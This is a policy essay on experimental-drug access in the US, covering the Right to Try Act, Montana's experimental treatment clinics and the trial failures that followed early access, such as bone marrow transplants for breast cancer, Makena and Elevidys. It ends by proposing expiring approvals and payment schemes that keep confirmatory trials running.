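Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of head and neck cancer in 2001. Her doctor had thought that one of two experimental drugs, cetuximab or gefitinib, might help her, but she didn't qualify for their trials and couldn't get either drug in any other way. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA in 2003. (Andrew von Eschenbach was the agency's head by the time the appeal court ruled.)

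The alliance relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's life or liberty without due process of law. It argued that this protects the right of terminally ill adults to take a drug that has passed Phase 1 if they have no approved treatment left. In May 2006 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, two to one. The full court reheard the case and ruled against the alliance in August 2007, eight to two.

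Courts recognise a right of this kind only if it is deeply rooted in American history and tradition. The alliance pointed out that until 1962 Americans could buy drugs that nobody had shown to work. The majority answered that governments had been restricting drugs they considered unsafe since long before then, and that passing Phase 1 doesn't show that a drug is safe. Without a fundamental right at stake, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its rules, and protecting patients from unknown dangers was enough. The two dissenters thought the majority should have asked whether people may try to save their own lives, which the law has long allowed them to do in self-defence, for example. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

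The ruling left Congress free to widen access, since the judges had decided only that the Constitution doesn't require it. They didn't have to decide whether the drugs would have helped Burroughs. In 2006 the FDA approved cetuximab for head and neck cancer, but a later trial found that gefitinib did no better than an old chemotherapy drug. Her doctor couldn't have known in 2001 which of the two was more likely to help her.

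### The Right to Try Act and its record

The campaign moved to the states. Science-Based Medicine traces the phrase "right to try" to 2012, when executives of a for-profit chain of cancer hospitals took the idea to the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute wrote a model bill, and 40 states had passed such laws by the time Congress acted. The state laws could do little alone because federal law still barred sponsors from shipping experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. The federal Act, which President Trump signed in May 2018, removed that obstacle for patients with life-threatening diseases. Congress named it after four people with ALS or Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

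According to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, sponsors supplied 12 drugs under the Act from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024, the latest year reported. The total is 21, or fewer if the same drug appears in more than one period. The agency doesn't publish the drugs' names, the number of patients or their outcomes.

Trump has said repeatedly, most recently in spring 2026, that the Act has saved thousands of lives. FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and got none, and Goldwater said privacy laws prevented it from tracking patients. Holly Fernandez Lynch, the bioethicist who had criticised the FDA's plausible mechanism framework, knew of "a handful of reported cases". If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 21 drugs would have had to save an average of about 95 people each, nearly all of whom had run out of approved treatments, and an experimental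 drug that did this would be famous.

The FDA could settle part of the argument now by publishing totals from the reports sponsors must send it each year, which list how many patients they treated and any serious side effects they know of. The totals would put an upper limit on the number of lives the Act has saved, though the actual number would remain unknown without a comparison group.

The Act may have helped patients indirectly. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported it in 2018 and now says it failed, but he credits the campaign with making compassionate use better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its form. The agency introduced the shorter form in 2016, two years after the first state laws, which fits his account. Alison Bateman-House, a critic of the Act at New York University, agrees that some patients probably learned from it about an option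 they already had.

### Why removing the FDA's permission changed so little

The Act removed a review that usually took days and nearly always ended in approval. It didn't give sponsors more of the drug, more staff or a way to make a profit. It protected them from lawsuits and limited how the FDA could use the results against a drug, but neither change seems to have persuaded many of them to provide access.

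Large companies had little reason to want right to try. Bateman-House points out that a sponsor that will soon ask the FDA to approve a drug gains nothing by avoiding the agency beforehand, and Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said they want the FDA involved. Doctors also seem to prefer the older route, compassionate use. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors that FactCheck.org cites, 46% had tried to get drugs through compassionate use and 14% through right to try.

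Supporters reply that the law addressed permission but not incentives. If a company loses money and staff time on every patient it treats, most companies will refuse, even when everyone else has agreed. This is a good explanation of what happened after 2018, and it probably fits Chimerix's experience. Reason's *Huntington’s patients shouldn’t need the FDA’s permission to take risks* (2026) still makes the older argument about liberty, but the liberty to take a drug does little for a patient if the sponsor won't supply it.

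Governments can pay sponsors for early access without leaving out the regulator. In France, a company can ask for early access to a promising drug for a serious or rare disease. If the authorities agree, public health insurance pays for the drug before it has its ordinary approval and price, and the company must collect data on the patients. If the company later agrees to a lower price, it must pay some of the money back. A narrower US law, passed in 2021, authorised up to $100 million a year for ALS, including grants that pay for compassionate use by people who can't join a trial. Montana instead lets companies charge patients.

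### Montana's clinics

Montana passed an ordinary right-to-try law in 2015. In 2023 it dropped the requirement that the patient be terminally ill, and in 2025 it created a licence for "experimental treatment centers". The state's detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026. *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, from the longevity news site Lifespan.io, explains that people who want anti-ageing drugs did much to shape the law. Ageing isn't officially a disease, so they needed a law that didn't require patients to have one.

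Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Patient requirements* (2025), the patient must evaluate the approved options, get a recommendation from a health care provider, give informed consent and have the provider document all this. The drug must have passed a Phase 1 trial, which may involve as few as ten healthy people, according to *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026). It must also either still be in a trial that the FDA has allowed or have a documented safety record from a medical institution that meets the state's standards.

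Each clinic must use a review board with at least five members, including a Montana doctor, an expert in clinical outcome data and an ethicist. The board must meet every month, and each treatment plan needs its approval after it has considered the risks and benefits. The clinic must report serious side effects to the state within five days. The board must also publish a yearly summary with total figures for side effects and treatment outcomes, which is more than the public learns about drugs used under the federal Act.

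The state health department refused several other safeguards that people asked for while it was drafting the rules. Clinics don't have to coordinate with a sponsor that is testing the same drug in an FDA trial, and the rules set no standards for advertising. A clinic must show patients the law that limits their right to sue, but it doesn't have to explain it in plain language. The department said that patients were responsible for understanding what they signed, which is a lot to expect of someone who is frightened, ill and about to pay for a drug that may never have been given to anyone with their disease.

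The only board so far is private, set up by Infinita, a group of companies founded by the longevity investor Niklas Anzinger. A sponsor pays $12,500 to apply to the board, and a clinic separately pays the state $10,000 to apply for a licence. MIT Technology Review reports that board members receive a flat fee from the sponsors' payments and that Anzinger says their decisions are independent. Three of the five members are respected researchers on ageing. One of them, Matt Kaeberlein, says he joined because a system with independent review and data collection would be better than sending patients to unregulated clinics abroad.

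Drug companies also pay the FDA for its reviews, and far more than $12,500, but they can't take a rejected application to another US agency. Anzinger says that other groups can set up boards in Montana, so a sponsor turned down by one board could look for a more lenient one. Science-Based Medicine warns that promoters of worthless treatments could create their own. The rules bar board members from having any stake in the clinics they oversee, but refer only to "professional standards" on ties to the companies whose drugs they review. The state could fix much of this by appointing the boards itself.

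### The first drug and the legal doubts

The board had cleared its first drug by early September 2026, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), and Anzinger expected at least ten applications over the following year. The first two applications came from a company with a drug for hearing loss and from WinSanTor, a San Diego company with a treatment for peripheral neuropathy, a painful kind of nerve damage. The cleared drug was presumably one of these.

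WinSanTor's case shows why a sponsor might choose Montana. Its drug, a skin treatment in Phase 2, contains pirenzepine, which doctors in some countries have long used against stomach ulcers. The company had already set up a compassionate-use programme, according to the PFS Foundation's *Compassionate Use Program for WinSanTor’s Peripheral Neuropathy Treatment Now in Place* (2025), and supporters were raising money online to speed it up. The PFS Foundation's *Rushing to Relieve Peripheral Neuropathy, WinSanTor Ditches FDA’s Compassionate Use Program* (2026) then announced that the company was switching to Montana. Its chief executive, Stanley Kim, says he will sell the drug at cost and hopes to gather data that will speed up approval.

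The foundation represents people who report lasting symptoms after taking finasteride, a hair-loss drug, and it hopes that pirenzepine will relieve their numbness. The evidence it cites is that pirenzepine increased the density of nerve fibres in people with diabetes, which is a surrogate endpoint in a different condition. A patient could pay for pirenzepine at a Montana clinic on the basis of that evidence.

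The clinics' legality under federal law is doubtful. Duane Morris' legal briefing *Montana Set to Become a "Wild West" Hub for Experimental Medical Treatments* (2025) says that federal law generally forbids access to drugs the FDA hasn't approved. Trials, compassionate use and the 2018 Act are exceptions, and a state can't add another, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A healthy person who wants to live longer doesn't fit any of the exceptions. Nor does a company that sells at a profit, because compassionate use and the 2018 Act let manufacturers recover only their direct costs, according to McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana's post-Phase I drug access law* (2026). A clinic that follows Montana's rules could therefore still help a sponsor break federal law.

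Montana's best defence is that states have always regulated the practice of medicine. But Goodwin (2026), another law firm, notes that drug development and approval have remained federal matters. In practice, much depends on whether the FDA chooses to act. Shops in many states have sold cannabis for years despite a federal ban because federal officials have mostly left them alone. A drug company is in a weaker position than a cannabis shop because it will need the FDA's approval later.

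For this reason, Thomas Joudinaud, who runs the French company Ceres Brain Therapeutics, has decided not to apply. The company's nasal spray is meant to carry energy to the brain cells of people with a rare genetic disease, and the father of a three-year-old boy with the disease has asked for it. Compassionate use isn't possible, because Ceres hasn't registered the drug with the FDA and doesn't yet manufacture it to the agency's standards. Joudinaud likes Montana's system but fears that an accident there would damage the company's standing with the FDA. When supporters asked the agency to promise not to penalise companies that take part, it only restated the federal Act. Chris Robertson, a health law specialist at Boston University, warns that a later administration could reverse any such promise.

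The father's complaint is fair, since his son may be too old to benefit by the time the spray is approved. But the spray has been tested in only one trial, in 48 healthy adults. Nobody has given it to a child or to anyone with the disease, so treating the boy with it would be an experiment.

### Treatments made for one person

The 2018 Act doesn't help patients whose treatment is made only for them, because such a treatment can't complete the Phase 1 trial the Act requires. In June 2026 Congressman Andy Biggs introduced the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act, and Senator Ron Johnson introduced a matching bill in the Senate. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that Biggs's bill would cover people with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases who have no approved options left. Arizona passed the first state law of this type in 2022.

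AI will make this gap matter more by helping people design such treatments, as Paul Conyngham did for his dog. But the case for bypassing the FDA is weakest for these treatments, because there are no earlier patients to learn from and only an experienced reviewer may be able to spot a design mistake. The FDA also isn't always the cause of delay. It cleared baby KJ's gene editor for compassionate use within a week, after doctors had spent months designing and making it. Congress would probably help more patients by paying for the manufacturing and giving the FDA enough specialist reviewers to decide that quickly every time.

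### Going abroad

Some patients go abroad for treatment instead. The Alpena News' *The FDA should grant Americans the right to try new cancer* (2026), an opinion column, describes a 19-year-old from South Carolina who flies to London every few months for a cancer treatment that an American company developed. Her doctors credit it with clearing a brain tumour. She understandably finds the arrangement absurd, though one recovery can't show how often the treatment works.

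Going to a hospital under a strict foreign regulator is very different from going to a clinic that faces hardly any checks. In 2016 doctors in Boston described a man who had gone to China, Argentina and Mexico for stem-cell injections after a stroke. A mass of someone else's cells was growing in his spine and had left him partly paralysed. A clinic in Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras where Anzinger is based, sells experimental gene and stem-cell therapies.

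Gizmodo reports that supporters want Montana to become a centre for medical tourism. People would be safer if they went to Montana's clinics instead of places with no review board and no hospital nearby. But the clinics would also draw people who would otherwise have stayed at home and taken nothing, and for them the comparison with Honduras is irrelevant. Nobody knows yet which group will be larger.

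### One drug, four routes

Suppose AI has designed a pill for ALS. It has passed Phase 1, in which 60 healthy volunteers took it for two weeks, and a Phase 2 trial is about to start. The sponsor has 40 employees and can spare enough of the drug to treat 100 people outside the trial for a year, at a cost of $20,000 each. A thousand people ask for it. Based on Chancellor's figures for neurology, the drug has roughly an 11% chance of approval.

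**Compassionate use.** The sponsor could treat 100 people too ill for the trial under a single plan. The FDA has seen the animal studies, so it could insist on monthly blood tests if the drug damaged rats' livers at high doses. The programme would cost $2 million, which a company of this size might not have.

**Federal right to try.** The drug qualifies because it has passed Phase 1 and is still in development. The sponsor would save some paperwork and a few days, and would be protected from lawsuits. But it would still have only 100 courses of the drug and a $2 million bill. The patients' doctors might also never learn about the findings in rats.

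In Montana, the sponsor could pay the board $12,500 and charge each patient $150,000. A hundred patients would bring in $15 million, leaving about $13 million after the cost of the drug. That might pay for 650 more courses of treatment or part of a Phase 3 trial, so supporters are right that the incentive is powerful. But treatment would go to people who could find $150,000, and the drug would have about an eight in nine chance of never being approved. Charging that price would also put the sponsor outside the federal Act, even though ALS is life-threatening.

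The sponsor has no reason to send its scarce supply overseas for patients who travel there. A foreign clinic might copy the molecule from the patent, but patients would then have to trust the clinic about what was in the pill.

For this drug, compassionate use is the best of the four options, provided someone funds it. A grant like those for ALS would cover the $2 million, which is much less than patients would pay in Montana. With ten applicants for every place, the fairest way to choose would be a lottery among those too ill for the trial. If the sponsor also monitored the applicants who lost the lottery, with their consent, it would have a randomised comparison group, although everyone would know who was taking the drug.

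## Keeping trials possible and withdrawing drugs that fail

A lottery can produce a comparison group only while a drug is scarce. Once pharmacies stock it, a trial may never find enough volunteers, and people who have already joined can leave. Participants who suspect they are on the placebo can ask their own doctors for the drug, and if enough do, both groups end up taking it.

In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a pill for a chronic liver disease. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that confirmatory testing failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, although patients on the drug did better than untreated people outside the trial. Its maker, Intercept, argued that the trial comparison was unreliable because people in the placebo group had left to take the drug. The FDA refused full approval, and in 2025 Intercept withdrew Ocaliva at the agency's request after new safety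 concerns. If Intercept was right about the trial, early access prevented a fair test of a drug that might have helped some patients; otherwise, patients had spent nine years taking a drug that didn't work and sometimes damaged the liver.

### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s, many cancer doctors believed that much higher doses of chemotherapy would save women with advanced breast cancer. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors removed some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells, gave her two to ten times the usual dose, and then put the cells back. Women who had this treatment seemed to live longer than other patients, but doctors had often chosen them because they were healthier to begin with.

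The FDA doesn't approve medical procedures, so hospitals could offer transplants without waiting for a trial. GAO's *Health Insurance Coverage of Autologous Bone Marrow Transplantation for Breast Cancer* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, estimated that 522 breast cancer patients had a transplant in 1989 and 4,000 in 1994. All 12 insurers that GAO interviewed paid for it, although 11 of them regarded it as experimental or not yet standard. Nine mentioned lawsuits or the fear of them. In 1993 a California jury had awarded $89 million in a case over an insurer's refusal to pay for a woman's transplant. By mid-1995 at least seven states had passed laws on covering the treatment, and the federal government required its employees' insurers to pay for it whether or not the patient joined a trial.

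Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute was struggling to fill three randomised trials that needed about 2,000 women in total. Two were enrolling at half the planned rate, and a fourth trial had closed for lack of patients. Only about 5% of the women having transplants for breast cancer were in the randomised trials. The trials needed only about 1,000 women to have transplants, and hospitals performed about 4,000 in 1994 alone. But a woman who thought a transplant was her best hope had no reason to accept a 50% chance of getting ordinary chemotherapy instead.

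Tr enrollment faced other obstacles besides easy access to transplants elsewhere. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Finds Better Information Key To ABMT Trial Accrual* reported that young mothers didn't want treatment far from home, and that some doctors feared losing patients' confidence if they admitted they didn't know which treatment was better. Some insurers also paid for transplants outside studies but refused to pay for women in trials, according to CancerNetwork's *More Insurers Covering ABMT, Despite Lack of Efficacy Data*.

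In May 1999, researchers presented two American trials and a Swedish one that found no gain in survival from transplants. A South African trial presented at the same meeting did report a gain, but its lead investigator had made up the data, according to Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010) in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*. He had also made up the data for a 1995 trial that had helped to convince doctors that transplants worked. *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation* reports that in the main American trial of women whose cancer had spread, 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

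In *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011) later pooled six trials with 866 women. Median survival was 2.16 years with a transplant and 2.02 without, again a difference that chance could explain. The transplant did significantly delay the cancer's growth, from 8.3 months to 11.0. The FDA often accepts that measure for cancer drugs, so a drug with the same results might well have received accelerated approval.

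*The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (Mello and Brennan, 2001) puts the number of patients treated in the 1990s at more than 41,000, though other estimates are nearer 30,000. A transplant cost at least $80,000, compared with $15,000 to $40,000 for ordinary chemotherapy, and more women died from the treatment. Some may have benefited. An overview of 15 trials in earlier-stage cancer, cited in a 2012 *Correction* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found no overall gain in survival but a one-third lower risk of death in women with one type of tumour. Fuller trials in the 1990s might have shown whether that benefit was real.

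Once doctors and patients had a clear answer, most acted on it. Within a year of the 1999 meeting, the number of transplants had fallen below 20% of its peak. If the trials had filled on schedule, thousands of women would probably have been spared the treatment.

### Convalescent plasma in two countries

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors hoped to treat patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, because it contains antibodies to the virus. In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic, working with the FDA, opened a national compassionate-use programme meant for 5,000 people. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme had enrolled 105,717 by late August, of whom about 95,000 received plasma. It reached all 50 states, including places with no trials, and fewer than 1% of patients had serious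 side effects. About a quarter of the patients died within 30 days, but the programme had no untreated group, so it was impossible to tell from its data whether more or fewer would have died without plasma.

Researchers had no untreated control group, so, as *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains, they compared patients who received plasma that happened to contain many antibodies with patients who received plasma containing few. Among about 3,000 people, 22% of those who received the strongest plasma died, compared with 30% of those who received the weakest. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and weak plasma might have done harm. When the FDA authorised plasma for emergency use on 23 August, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said it would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. He had misread a relative difference between two treated groups as a count of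 lives saved, and he conceded the next day that his critics were right.

British doctors had been randomising patients since May in RECOVERY, a trial run from Oxford University. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 11,558 patients, 24% in each group died within 28 days (1,399 of 5,795 in the plasma group and 1,408 of 5,763 in the usual-care group). The result rules out a reduction in the death rate of more than about 7%. Ten smaller trials, with 1,495 patients in total, had together suggested a 23% reduction, but the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers added RECOVERY's results.

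On average, the American programme enrolled this many people every 16 days. If it had randomised even a fifth of its patients, doctors could probably have had an answer before the August authorisation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because the United States has thousands of separately run hospitals instead of a single national health service like Britain's, and few trials were ready when the first patients needed treatment. One New York institution had filed 45 emergency requests in two weeks. But the Mayo Clinic soon had a website through which almost any hospital could enrol a patient, and the site could also have assigned patients at random. Senefeld and colleagues suggest their programme as a model for future epidemics. It is a good model for delivering a treatment quickly, but a future version should randomise patients until doctors know whether the treatment works.

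RECOVERY also succeeded because it added little work for busy hospitals. Staff filled in short online forms, and much of the remaining data came from health records. The trial used no dummy infusion, so everyone knew who was getting plasma, but that knowledge could hardly affect whether a patient was alive 28 days later. Only 17 people in the usual-care group received plasma, which kept the comparison clean. That would have been much harder if any British doctor could have ordered plasma on request.

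### Trials that patients will join

The most direct remedy is to enrol patients in the confirmatory trial before the drug goes on sale. Precision Medicine Online cites a study of cancer drugs in which sponsors confirmed a benefit after a median of 3.1 years if the trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.5 years if it wasn't. Part of that gap may exist because well-funded companies start trials earlier and run them better. But a late start can also cause long delays. The FDA approved the lymphoma drug Folotyn in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way, and enrolment became harder as doctors made the drug part of normal care. The current trial is due to finish in 2030.

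Requiring companies to enrol trial patients before approval can delay access. A trial that needs 600 people and enrols 30 a month takes 20 months to fill, and patients outside it would have to wait that long if the FDA required full enrolment before approval. Requiring only the first few patients adds almost no delay but gives little protection. The FDA could reasonably choose a point in between, and require more enrolment where patients are likely to leave the trial once they can buy the drug. Some small companies also can't pay for a trial until they have a product to sell.

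When a drug is scarce, a lottery can be a fair way to distribute it and can help show whether it works. In 1947 Britain had too little streptomycin, a new antibiotic, for everyone with tuberculosis. The Medical Research Council randomly assigned 107 patients either to the drug or to bed rest alone, the usual treatment. Six months later, 4 of the 55 on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest. Families may still find a lottery cruel, as some patient groups said in 2020 when Novartis used one to give away a gene therapy for babies with a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Organisers can give the sickest people better odds, as long as researchers then compare winners and losers who had the same odds.

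Several drugs can share one control group. Suppose three companies each want to compare 100 people on their drug with 100 on a placebo. Separate trials would need 600 people, half of them on placebo. A joint trial would need only 400, and each volunteer would have a three in four chance of getting a drug. The HEALEY trial in ALS, which began in 2020, uses a similar design. The companies have to agree on who can join and what to measure, which takes time. Also, if the shared placebo group does unusually badly by chance, all three drugs will look better than they are.

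Researchers testing one drug can give volunteers a better chance of receiving it by assigning more of them to the drug than to the placebo, but the trial then needs more people to be equally precise. The table starts from a trial that would need 400 people with equal groups.

| Drug to placebo | People needed | Number on placebo | Chance of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
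| 2 to 1 | 450 | 150 | 33% |
| 3 to 1 | 533 | 133 | 25% |
| 5 to 1 | 720 | 120 | 17% |

Assigning two people to the drug for every one on placebo, instead of equal numbers, is usually worthwhile, since 50 extra volunteers mean 50 fewer people on placebo. Raising the ratio from three to one to five to one takes 187 extra volunteers and leaves only 13 fewer people on placebo. It also exposes far more people to a drug that may turn out to be harmful.

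Sponsors sometimes offer a registry, which records what happens to everyone who takes a drug. Registries are cheap and nobody gets a placebo. They can reveal rare side effects, show which patients are getting the drug and follow them for years. But they can't reliably show a modest benefit, however many people they include. The plasma programme included more than 100,000 and still couldn't. The FDA should welcome registries in addition to randomised trials, but seldom accept them as a substitute.

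### What Congress changed in 2022

In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 drugs with accelerated approval and unfinished confirmatory trials. Trials for 35 of them were past their original completion dates, by more than a year and a half on average. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with late trials. The other drugs' trials were not late, although some had very generous deadlines. The FDA had given Aduhelm's maker about nine years.

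Congress responded that December with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way. Under the agency's later draft guidance, a trial normally counts as under way if the sponsor has set a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and is making progress. To withdraw a drug, the agency must explain its reasons, let the sponsor respond and appeal, and invite public comment. It no longer has to hold the long formal hearing that the old rules required.

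The FDA has used its power over trials, but not consistently. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, and its maker, Regeneron, said the only problem was that the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough people. European regulators approved the drug five months later, so the stricter American rule left patients in the United States waiting longer. In September 2025, however, the FDA approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a disease that weakens the heart and muscles, before the confirmatory trial had begun enrolling. Fewer than 150 Americans have the disease, and the drug's small maker had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive on approval. These circumstances made an exception easier to justify than it would be for a common cancer.

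Withdrawals have become more common too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. Most of the companies agreed to the withdrawals, and the increase began before FDORA, so the law can't be the only cause. The average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal of a cancer use also fell, from 9.5 years in 1992 to 2013 to 3.2 years in 2014 to 2024. Part of that fall may be misleading, because the data can't yet include late withdrawals of recently approved drugs.

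Only the maker of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, has fought a withdrawal under the new procedure. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval seven months after proposing to do so. But the company had already stopped selling it in the United States, so few patients had reason to object. A drug that thousands of people were still taking would be a harder test of the procedure.

### Makena: four years to remove a failed drug

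Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. In a 2003 trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The FDA considered this reduction reasonably likely to mean healthier babies and asked for a larger trial to check.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
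| March 2019 | The maker announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the maker appeals |
| October 2022 | The FDA holds a hearing, and advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the drug |

In the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women, 11% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. Babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The evidence hardly changed over the next four years, and doctors could still prescribe the drug throughout that time.

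FDORA should shorten the last part of this timeline, but it would not have shortened the first part. The confirmatory trial was already enrolling when the FDA approved Makena, and it still took about nine years. Once American women could get the injections from their own doctors, few wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited most of their volunteers in Russia and Ukraine. Early approval had therefore helped to cause the shortage of American volunteers, which the company then used to defend the drug. It argued that the result didn't apply to American women, especially Black women, who have a higher risk of premature birth. The FDA found no convincing benefit in any group, including the Americans in the trial.

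### Elevidys: wider approval after a failed trial

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by Sarepta, which also makes eteplirsen. A single infusion, which costs $3.2 million, uses a modified virus to deliver instructions for making a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk.

The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, randomly assigned 125 boys to Elevidys or a placebo. A year later, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the others 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The treated boys did better on some other measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. Parents told the FDA that these gains mattered to them. In June 2024 Peter Marks, the official in charge of gene therapies, overruled FDA reviewers and gave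 Elevidys full approval for boys aged four and over who could walk. He also granted accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

The parents were right that getting up from the floor matters, and it might have been a better main outcome for the trial. But when researchers measure many things, a useless drug will often do well on one or two of them by chance. Marks could have asked for a second trial with the parents' preferred measures as its main outcomes.

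In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. A man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus, also died. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying boys who could walk, then paused all shipments on 22 July. Families campaigned to get the treatment back. On 28 July, after concluding that Elevidys had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil, the FDA said shipments for boys who could walk could resume.

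That November the FDA removed its approval for patients who can't walk and added its strongest type of warning, about liver damage. In April 2026, Kaltenboeck and colleagues described the treatment as available to boys who can still walk. They criticised the agency for demanding the halt without going through its usual withdrawal process, which would have given families a say. That criticism is fair for a permanent withdrawal, but a short pause while officials investigate deaths can't wait for public comment. The FDA should still say in advance what would lead it to impose a pause and what would end it.

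Withdrawing a gene therapy also protects patients less than withdrawing a pill does. People stop taking a pill when it leaves the market, but a boy who has had Elevidys can't have the treatment undone, and his antibodies to the virus that delivers it may rule out other gene therapies. If most boys with a rare disease are treated in the first two years, a later withdrawal will also protect few new patients. One-time treatments therefore need stronger evidence before approval, even if the approval can be reversed.

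Sarepta's other drugs show how long an unconfirmed approval can last. The company still hasn't produced confirmatory results for eteplirsen, which the FDA approved in 2016. In November 2025 it reported that two similar drugs had made no significant difference to how well patients climbed stairs after 96 weeks, but it still plans to ask for full approval.

### Japan's approvals that expire

In the United States, a drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until somebody removes it. In Japan, by contrast, regulators have been able since 2014 to approve a cell or gene therapy for up to seven years if early studies suggest that it is safe and probably works. Public insurance pays for it during that time. To keep selling it, the company must apply again with better evidence.

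The first product approved this way was HeartSheet, in 2015. Doctors grew sheets of cells from a patient's thigh muscle and laid them on the failing heart. The main evidence came from a study of seven patients with no control group. In 2024 a government panel decided that the company, Terumo, had not shown that the treatment worked, and HeartSheet left the market. That year AnGes also withdrew its application for full approval of Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, after follow-up studies failed to reproduce its earlier results.

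An expiry date makes it easier to remove an unproven treatment. Japanese regulators did not have to fight a long legal case over either product, as the FDA did over Makena. But patients could still get HeartSheet for nearly nine years, because the government extended its original five-year term. An expiry date also doesn't improve the evidence. Terumo's follow-up study compared treated patients with a control group that was not randomly assigned.

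A combination of the two systems would work better than either. Accelerated approval could expire on a fixed date unless the sponsor had finished a randomised trial. Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed feared that automatic expiry would prevent the FDA from using its judgment, for example when a trial in a rare disease was late for good reasons. The FDA could address this by granting one extension and publishing its reasons. It would need enough staff for the reviews, which is a serious concern after recent layoffs.

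### Paying less until a drug is proven

A sponsor selling an unproven drug at full price has little financial reason to hurry its confirmatory trial, because success may add few sales and failure could end them. Insurers could change this by paying less until the trial succeeds. Suppose 2,000 people a year take a drug priced at $100,000, and insurers pay half until the sponsor confirms a benefit. Each year of delay then costs the sponsor $100 million.

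Companies make three main objections to the discount. The first is that small firms need early sales to pay for their trials. This is often true, though a guaranteed higher price after success would help them borrow. The second is that companies might set a higher starting price to offset the discount. Insurers could prevent that by basing the price on the value of the hoped-for benefit. The third and weakest is that a discount punishes a company that runs an honest trial and gets a disappointing result. That company would still have been paid, though less than it wanted, for a drug that didn't work.

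Patients worry more about delays. The American insurer Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs for the first 18 months after accelerated approval. Someone with a fast-moving disease could lose the ability to walk or swallow in that time. The patients Kaltenboeck and colleagues consulted also objected to high prices, but they didn't accept delayed access as a way to control costs. Patients are better off when insurers pay a lower price than when they refuse to pay, as long as the company is still willing to sell the drug.

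Insurers can also pay only for patients who join a trial, as Medicare did with Aduhelm. This helps trials recruit enough patients. According to GAO, in the 1990s the US military's health programme covered transplants for breast cancer only within the three randomised trials. If every insurer had done the same, the trials would probably have filled much sooner. But people who live far from a trial, or are too ill to join one, get no coverage. Insurers could reduce this unfairness by paying for travel and by covering people whom the trial excludes.

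Another approach is to refund the price when a treatment fails in a particular patient. The maker of Zynteglo, a gene therapy for the inherited blood disorder beta thalassaemia, proposed spreading $2.1 million over five yearly payments tied to results. This can work for beta thalassaemia because patients need regular transfusions, and it is obvious whether they have stopped needing them. It would work badly for ALS, where some people decline slowly even without treatment, so insurers might pay in full for a drug that had done nothing. Refunds are also hard to collect if the patient changes insurer or the drug's maker goes bankrupt.

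Raising a drug's price after a successful trial avoids most of these problems, because the trial compares groups and nobody has to judge each patient's result. But Medicare and Medicaid penalize companies that raise prices faster than inflation, so Congress would have to exempt increases that follow a successful trial.

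## Preparing for many AI-discovered drugs at once

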